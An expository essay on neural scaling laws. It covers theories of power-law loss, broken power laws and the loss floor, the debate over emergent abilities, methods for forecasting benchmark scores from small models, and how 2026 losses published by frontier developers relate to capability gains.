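In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to the amount of data. They prove that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) if the target and the model are both smooth and the model fits every training example exactly. Of the results described here, this one comes closest to guaranteeing that the law continues. But text doesn't meet the conditions, because the same passage can continue in many ways. Even for standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues call the relation between exponent and dimension "less clear".

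In their experiments, changing the input data or adding noise to it strongly affected the exponent, but merging image categories into broader ones did not. An exponent measured on one collection of text may therefore be wrong for another.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) explains the power law by how often different skills are needed. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, that a model either has each one or lacks it, and that models learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). Rarer skills take more text to learn because their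 examples are further apart, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1).

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, at a particular network size or amount of training data, but the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly, but on most tokens it fell at several model sizes. The theory can explain this only if most predictions draw on several skills.

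Measured exponents only partly support the theory, which requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the one for parameters. The original Chinchilla constants agree (0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters), but the 2020 study found the reverse (0.095 and 0.076), as did Epoch AI's refit of Chinchilla (0.37 and 0.35). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) raises another problem. If the frequency of skills were exactly inversely proportional to their rank, the theory would predict no improvement with size, which contradicts observation.

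The skills theory does not guarantee that the law will continue. It would continue if the skills that no model has learned yet also followed the power law, but nobody can list those skills. In the Pythia family, six models lay on a line with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the fit.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examines how a network stores what it knows. A language model handles more than 50,000 tokens, and even more concepts, using internal vectors with at most a few thousand dimensions. It could give each of the most frequent items its own dimension and ignore the rest, in which case the loss would depend on how frequent the items are, much as in the skills theory. Or it could represent all the items as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.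 Every item then interferes slightly with the others. When many directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference and the loss it causes. This holds for many distributions of item frequencies.

Four families of open models fit this pattern, with losses that fell roughly as 1/m. The pattern also agrees with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width m, its parameter count N grows as m³, so 1/m becomes N^(−1/3). But the theory comes from a toy network without the layers that do most of a language model's computation, so it explains only the loss from storing more items than the network has dimensions. That loss would disappear once the network had as many dimensions as items, because the items would no longer have to overlap.

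### How a scaling law can bend

These theories derive similar curves from different causes, so another point on the line does little to show which is right or where the trend would end. The curve can also change slope on the way. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such changes with a smoothly broken power law, which joins several straight segments on logarithmic axes. With a single break, the formula is:

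y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the input that grows, and a is the floor. The first segment has slope c₀, c₁ is the change in slope at the break, and f sets how gradual that change is. The symbol d, used earlier for the number of dimensions, now marks the location of the break. When x is far below d, the last bracket is nearly 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. When x is far above d, the slope is c₀ + c₁. Each further break adds another bracket.

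A forecaster can miss a break that is still ahead because it may barely affect the loss at smaller scales. Suppose the curve becomes shallower by 0.1 at a sharp break, with f = 0.2. At a tenth of the scale of the break, the reducible loss differs from the extended line by about two parts in ten million, far too little for any experiment to detect. At ten times the scale of the break, it is 26 percent higher than the line implies. With a gradual break (f = 1), the deviation at a tenth of the scale would be about 1 percent, which careful experiments might detect.

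Caballero and colleagues found the same limit in practice when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the later part of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, even though each point averaged more than a thousand runs. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points up to 415. Most fitting methods also produce a single best curve with no range of uncertainty, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes, so their forecasts don't show how wrong they could be.

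Breaks have mattered little so far for the loss of language models. Caballero and colleagues compared formulas on five series of models trained on growing amounts of text. A pure power law missed the held-out losses by 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Adding a floor brought most of the improvement, cutting the error to between 0.03 and 0.17 percent. Allowing breaks as well gave errors of 0.04 to 0.10 percent.

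*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law so that parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can all vary together. The new formula can describe a loss that rises again when the learning rate is too high or the model repeats its training text too often. On runs from the Chinchilla study, its typical extrapolation error was 0.4 percent, against 1.7 percent for the usual sum of two penalties. On another set of transformers, trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8 and 7.2 percent respectively.

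These errors are on held-out runs, which matters because a formula with so many constants could fit almost anything. The full formula also extrapolated best on eight of nine language tasks when compared with simpler versions that are mathematically just as flexible. On a puzzle where networks show no progress for the first few hundred training steps, it predicted the later drop in loss. But it does not solve the problem of distant breaks, because a noise-free simulation showed that the fitted runs have to lie close to a break to predict it.

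### The unknown floor

Even a curve with no breaks flattens as it approaches the irreducible loss, also called the entropy of the text. A model's loss can't be lower than the entropy, so each better model lowers the upper limit on what the entropy could be, but it doesn't show that the entropy is above zero.

The available estimates of the lowest achievable loss come from extrapolating fitted formulas to infinite compute. The original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, meaning that an ideal predictor would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Epoch AI's refitted floor of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.2. Neither figure applies to other text, such as OpenAI's codebase.

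Many studies fit the loss curve without a floor, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that nearly all such fits give an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Extrapolating with that exponent from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 to a hundred times the compute gives a loss of 1.54, which is below both estimates of the floor.

The next table uses the published Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor on the loss, to show how much a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss from different starting points. Parameters and tokens grow by the same factor.

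| Starting point | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in total loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.32 | 10 percent | 29 percent |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4 percent | 29 percent |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2 percent | 29 percent |

Every row follows the same law, and the reducible part of the loss falls just as fast at the end as at the beginning. But the improvement in total loss shrinks from 10 percent to 2, so anyone who watched only the total might conclude that scaling was failing. Because the slope changes, an exponent fitted without a floor also depends on the range of compute the runs cover. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted relation between loss and compute varies with the range of compute and the training curves that researchers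 include.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a real break in the curve as the loss floor. Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute and got a loss of 1.89. That would be well above the loss predicted by the published constants, but almost exactly what the refitted constants predict. A forecaster who raises the estimated floor after every disappointing run can always claim that the law still holds. The distinction matters in practice because better data or a better network might fix a break in the curve, but no method can remove irreducible loss.

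### Where the predictions have held

OpenAI trained GPT-4 and its small predecessors with the same methodology, and the public tests also kept the same network design and training data from the small runs to the large ones. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* shows that extrapolation sometimes failed outside familiar conditions. Models trained on filtered English web text had predictable losses on German, which surprised the researchers, but predictions of their losses on computer code often had large errors. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter fell off the trend.

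The evidence supports forecasts of loss when the text is similar to that used to fit the curve and the model is trained with the same recipe. Public tests support extrapolating by a factor of a few hundred, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 supports a factor of about 10,000. A developer who changes the data mix or network design between the small runs and the large one has to fit a new curve first.

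## Predicting scores on particular tasks

A developer who has forecast a large model's loss to within 1 percent still doesn't know whether the model will be able to add two four-digit numbers, because the few tokens that involve addition barely affect the average loss. Scores on some tasks stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then climb quickly. These cases started a dispute over whether anyone can forecast particular abilities at all.

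### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near random guessing until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

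| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite a false answer) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

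The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat trend in scores can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. Extending the flat trend would therefore have given the wrong prediction, and the developers' explanation for it was apparently wrong too.

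Wei and colleagues point out that better training data or a different way of using the model can lower the thresholds. For example, training models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

If new abilities can appear suddenly, a larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They start with a model that gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If all n tokens must be right and the errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table gives this probability for a 20-token answer.

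| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | about 1 in a million | 10 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.2 |

The model improves a lot when its accuracy per token rises from 50 to 80 percent, but its score stays close to zero. The score then rises from 12 to 82 as accuracy goes from 90 to 99 percent. Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady improvement across the whole range.

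The rule mainly delays the rise rather than making it instantaneous. Suppose the loss on these tokens fell with model size at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, with no floor. Making a model nine times larger would then raise its success rate from 1 percent to 12 percent, and a further thousandfold increase in size would raise it to 82 percent. Such a curve can still look like a step, because a test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1 percent from zero, and because researchers usually have only a few models to plot. The public GPT-3 family had four, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so any rise between those two looked like a single jump.

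Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on that family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, accuracy on longer answers jumped abruptly as model size increased. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

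They also examined BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The jumps in scores for LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared when they rescored its multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

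### What a smoother score leaves open

All-or-nothing scoring is right for many uses. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Predicting when a model will be able to do such work requires the success rate on whole answers, even if that rate changes unevenly.

A smooth measure helps with that only if a forecaster can predict it very precisely and convert it into the success rate. In the 20-token example, a forecaster who predicts 97 percent accuracy per token when the truth is 95 will predict a success rate of 54 percent instead of 36. With a thousand tokens, raising per-token accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent raises the success rate from 37 to 90 percent. The conversion is also approximate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not really independent, and a long task usually allows several correct answers and some chance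 to fix mistakes.

The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were flat. They noted that this did not let anyone predict the scale at which the score would rise. They also noted that abilities emerge on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors could accumulate. The critics have a good case that underlying progress is often gradual, but that doesn't mean the useful score is predictable, as Schaeffer's own later work shows.

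### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice question looks like an easy case, since the answer is a single choice from a short list. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how researchers compute such a score from a model's probabilities. They used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

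- take the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written;
- divide by the total probability of the listed options, to get the correct answer's share;
- count the question as right if that share is the largest.

For every question, they measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90 percent of the questions. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.) After the division, only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share again. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

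Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict mostly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 percent and the only alternative 1 percent. The correct answer has 67 percent of their combined probability, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, as a scaling law would predict, but its share of the combined probability falls to 44 percent and the model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers as well as the right one, and ordinary scaling laws don't cover the wrong answers.

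The Brier score doesn't fix this, because it uses the same shares. It makes the curve less abrupt, which is why it was used in 2023, but a less abrupt curve isn't necessarily easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score did little or nothing to restore the lost correlation with compute.

If a tempting wrong answer gains probability faster than the right one, larger models will score worse. Researchers call this inverse scaling, and held a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find examples. One was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, whatever its outcome. Among smaller models, scores fell as size increased, but OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well. A forecaster who had extended the falling line would therefore have been wrong, as would one who had extended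 the flat line for Word in Context.

### From compute to loss to score

The most common way to forecast a score splits the problem in two. A scaling law predicts the loss, and a second curve, fitted to models that already exist, converts loss into a score. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, whose loss forecasts came within 0.7 percent, also tried this. It models the average error rate on a set of tasks as

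Err = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are constants to fit. At high loss the last term is tiny and the error stays near ε, roughly the level of guessing. As the loss falls, the term grows and the error drops.

The researchers fitted this curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point. The extrapolation factor was about 24. The runs used to predict scores took about eleven times as much compute as those used to predict loss.

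Two choices made the forecast easier. The researchers predicted an average over 17 tasks, which lets errors on single tasks cancel, and they say that single tasks can be difficult to predict. They also chose those 17 from a set of 46 because at least one small model already beat chance on each by 10 points or more. This excludes the tasks on which small models show no ability yet, which matter most to safety forecasters. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) says that other two-stage methods, such as one by Chen and colleagues, have the same restriction.

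Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict scores on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each. The targets were the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, at the end of their main pretraining stage. Training the whole ladder took about 1 percent of the compute used to train the targets.

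They used the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark's questions instead of general loss. They predicted this loss from parameter and token counts with a Chinchilla-type formula, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance accuracy, rises, and levels off near a perfect score. The two target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder.

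On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the true scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. The worst predictions were for ARC-Challenge, where they missed the true score by about 17 percent. Much of the error came from noise. Forecasts tended to be poor for tasks on which a small model's loss fluctuated between the last few saved copies of a training run. The researchers had excluded two other benchmarks from the main set because they were too noisy.

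The question format also mattered. Bhagia and colleagues scored a model by which answer text it gave the highest probability. The more familiar format lists the options and asks for a letter, but models can't do that reliably until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion would show only guessing. They got a predictable curve partly by choosing the format in which the ability appears early. That choice makes sense for a developer comparing training recipes, but it is less useful for predicting when models will manage the harder format.

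### Straight from compute to score

A forecaster can also skip the loss and fit the score directly to compute or model size. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in one step on the same ladder, the average error rose from about 4 points to more than 30. A direct fit does better when the small models already score well above chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Krajewski and colleagues (2026) restrict their direct method to such models.

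The best-known direct prediction is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability, described in the GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI predicted performance on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer checks by running the code. It extrapolated from models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less, and registered its predictions before training ended. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. If a model succeeds with probability pⁿ, the logarithm of its success rate is n times the logarithm of p, so it improves as smoothly as the per-token loss.

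The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a problem that no small model ever solves provides no usable data for the fit. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and showed the result for one group. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest problems.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* offers a way to get useful information from models that fail a task completely. It uses Delphi, a series of open models pretrained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths word problems, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP gets between 0.5 and 2 percent right. The largest, with 25 billion parameters, gets 25.9 percent. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicts a score 13 points too low for this model. Adding models up to 10²² FLOP,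 a tenth of the largest model's compute, improves the forecast by only one point.

The researchers made the problems easier by adjustable amounts. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words blanked out, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. Even weak models then solved some problems, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. One formula describes compute and help together:

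accuracy = max(F, G + (A − G)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and H is the amount of help. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, F is the score from near-guessing, and G and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve. Because β₁C and β₂H are added together, a given amount of help has the same effect as a certain increase in compute. The forecaster uses the scores of small models with help to find the shape of the curve, then sets H to zero to predict a large model's score without help.

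With the stronger model as helper, the formula predicted the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 points, using only data from models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP. This was a 1,000-fold extrapolation on a task where the small models had shown almost no ability. Using a helper reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, tested on school maths, competition maths and a set of very hard exam questions.

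I would put more weight on this result if it rested on more than one series of models.<br>

Delphi is the only one of the five families that its developers built as a scaling series, with a single data recipe. The forecast also depended on repeated runs. The average error was 10.2 points with one training run at each budget, and 3.3 points with several runs that differed only in their random starting point. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after looking at scores from whole families, including the largest models, which a real forecaster could not do. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, so it can't yet predict much about tasks nobody has solved.

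### Across model families and with learned predictors

All the methods described so far need a series of models trained in the same way. Outsiders rarely have one for the systems they care about, so some researchers pool models from many developers. Ruan and colleagues (2024) extracted a common ability factor from the benchmark scores of public models and related it to compute. Pooling provides many more data points but makes them harder to compare. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models with similar training compute differ widely after post-training. It also cites a finding that training on the test tasks makes scores look more predictable from compute but mixes in the effect of release date, because newer models have had more of this training.

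Loss also predicts task scores poorly when the models come from different families. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared the ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36. They then had each model read solutions written by stronger models and recorded 80 statistics, such as how often the next token of the solution was among the model's top guesses. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights.

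This doesn't contradict the two-stage results. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work which found that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they share the same pretraining data, even if their size or design differs. But models from different developers have different pretraining data and usually different post-training.

Patel and colleagues also used their statistics to forecast a training run's later scores from its early stages. Over an 18-fold range of compute, these forecasts had roughly half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

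*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of open models. The network predicts how a model's accuracy will develop from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. A learned predictor can capture plateaus and declines that no simple formula allows for. But it was trained on existing models, so there is little reason to trust its predictions about kinds of progress that none of them has shown.

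### How often the trend is regular

These successes mostly involve tasks that researchers selected for being predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from which *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* had taken its 17. It found that only 18 of the 46, or 39 percent, improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to read.

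That 39 percent is not a general success rate for forecasts. The largest models had 6.9 billion parameters, and some tasks with no trend might show one in larger models. The straight-line test also counts sudden rises as failures, although an S-shaped curve might fit some of them. Still, the tasks came from widely used benchmarks, so irregular trends are not limited to unusual tasks.

The text used to measure loss can change the apparent trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sentence that continues a scene, both sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models seemed to do far better than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, which lowers a model's loss on code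 without teaching it much about everyday scenes. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

Whether scores follow a trend also depends on the details of the experiment. Two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA with different numbers of answer options. One group's scores followed a clean curve, and the other's went up and down. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared when the range was wider.

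Some irregularity may come from poor tuning of the small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with a few million parameters are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law for loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. They expect the problem to be worse for forecasts of task scores, because later training stages have their own settings. Better tuning could therefore raise the share of predictable tasks, though their experiment measured only loss.

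Choosing between training recipes is easier than forecasting a score, because the developer only needs to rank the recipes correctly. Patel and colleagues used tiny models to rank 25 collections of training text for a billion-parameter model, and matched the accuracy of direct testing with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite a study in which simply comparing small models picked the best data at least as well as fitting scaling laws did. Developers get much of the everyday value of small experiments from such rankings, which help little in predicting what the next large model will be able to do.

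### How far the tests reach

The table compares tests that report how far they extrapolated.

| Method | Largest model predicted | Extrapolation factor | Error | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss, then score (*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*) | 6.9 billion parameters | about 24 | within 1 point | average of 17 tasks that small models could partly do |
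| Task loss, then score (Bhagia and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | about 80 and 200 | about 4 points on average | 8 multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Size and data straight to score (Bhagia and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | about 80 and 200 | more than 30 points on average | the same 8 benchmarks |
| Compute straight to score (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 25 billion parameters | 10 | 12 points | school maths problems |
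| Compute straight to score (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 25 billion parameters | 1,000 | 13 points | school maths problems |
| Compute and help to score (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 25 billion parameters | 1,000 | within 3 points | school maths problems with worked solutions |
| Compute to average log success rate (OpenAI) | GPT-4, size undisclosed | about 1,000 | no figure published | short programming problems, without the hardest |

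An error of 12 or 13 points is large when the true score is 25.9 percent, because the forecast is about half that.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a rate that Josh You of Epoch AI called ambitious, a factor of 24 covers about two years, 200 a little over three, and 1,000 a little over four. A ten-year forecast would need a factor of almost 10 million, about ten thousand times the largest in the table.

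Apart from OpenAI's, the tests in the table also stop well below the scale of current systems. The largest target among them, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, was trained with 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Gopher in 2021. That model and the largest Delphi model had only been pretrained, whereas the systems that forecasters care about also go through extensive post-training. The tasks are short questions with known answers, which a model completes in one attempt.

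## Whether loss tracks the progress of frontier models

The models in those tests are small by current standards, and developers have rarely published losses for their largest systems. Three did so in late 2026. In November, OpenAI released a series of losses for models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits tied to loss. Microsoft then published the loss of one of its own models, and Anthropic published a loss curve in December. These releases let outsiders compare several years of losses with products they had used.

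### The published losses

OpenAI tested base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, on its own code. The table gives some of the losses, along with Microsoft's figure and the range where OpenAI expects the next surprises. The third column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the actual next token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
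|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | none given |
| OpenAI model, not named | 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematics problems |
| OpenAI's forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Most of the fall came in 2026. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted for the period since February, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the forecast range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate. The steeper line is fitted to only nine months of releases and leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. According to Mowshowitz, that model has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, the latest publicly named model on the chart.

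Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, put MAI-2 Base in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. The comparison is unusually direct because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called that access a special case.

Kaplan plotted Anthropic's losses over time next to OpenAI's, and both curves fall. Anthropic's curve is further evidence of the direction of progress, but it can't show which company is ahead unless both used the same text and tokenizer. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is good enough for now, since he cares most about how loss changes from one model to the next within a family. Kaplan also examined the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.

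### Almost three years at nearly the same loss

The slope Cotra and Denain fitted supports Mowshowitz's observation that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and early 2026, which is about as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone (0.08).

OpenAI's products improved greatly in the same period. In 2024 the company introduced o1, a model that tries another approach to a problem when one fails. Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward for large language models* reports that the preview version topped LiveBench, a ranking of large models. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that the technique "has finally worked" in language models, though he thought this had so far been shown conclusively only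 in competitive programming and mathematics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with dramatic gains in reasoning from o1 to GPT-5, and with the models' ability to pursue an objective through long software tasks.

The losses of base models don't reflect any of this. For example, GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 could do far more. OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 to reason at length, and GPT-5.5 benefited from another year of work on post-training methods.

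Pachocki's view that later techniques mostly draw out what pretraining has built could explain the flat years as the time it took to exploit what a loss of 0.91 had made possible. GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, and OpenAI built its reasoning models because researchers had noticed this. This view may well be right about where reasoning models came from, but it makes loss a bad guide to when capabilities will improve. A forecaster who knew in 2023 that GPT-4 had unused potential would still have needed to know how much there was and how long OpenAI would take to find it.

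METR's investigation of Anthropic allows a rough estimate of how much progress comes from pretraining. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster than before. If pretraining sped up sevenfold at both companies, its contribution is proportional to the fall in loss, and everything else kept its old pace, then pretraining must have supplied only about a sixth of the earlier progress for the total rate to double. METR's range puts that share between a twentieth and a third.

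This calculation is crude. It combines one company's loss with another's benchmark scores, and other sources of progress probably sped up too. METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI systems doing AI research, which could improve any stage of training. The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when unreleased models are added. Still, it looks very unlikely that the same drop in loss always brings the same gain in capability.

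There is still a good case for tracking loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better measure than training compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers the loss even if the developer spends no more on chips.

### Tokenizers, code and a small test set

Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact of tokenization. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. If GPT-4's tokenizer splits a passage into 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.91 per token gives a total loss of 910. If a newer tokenizer splits the same passage into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well appears worse, because its loss per token is 910/950, or about 0.96.

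Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If so, OpenAI's pretraining improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart shows. How much more depends on how differently the two tokenizers split OpenAI's code. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

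Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes. That length is the same for every tokenizer. MAI-2 Base's loss of 0.819 equals 1.18 bits per token, which would be about 0.30 bits per byte if tokens of this code averaged four bytes. Developers with different tokenizers could then compare models, provided they also agreed on a test text.

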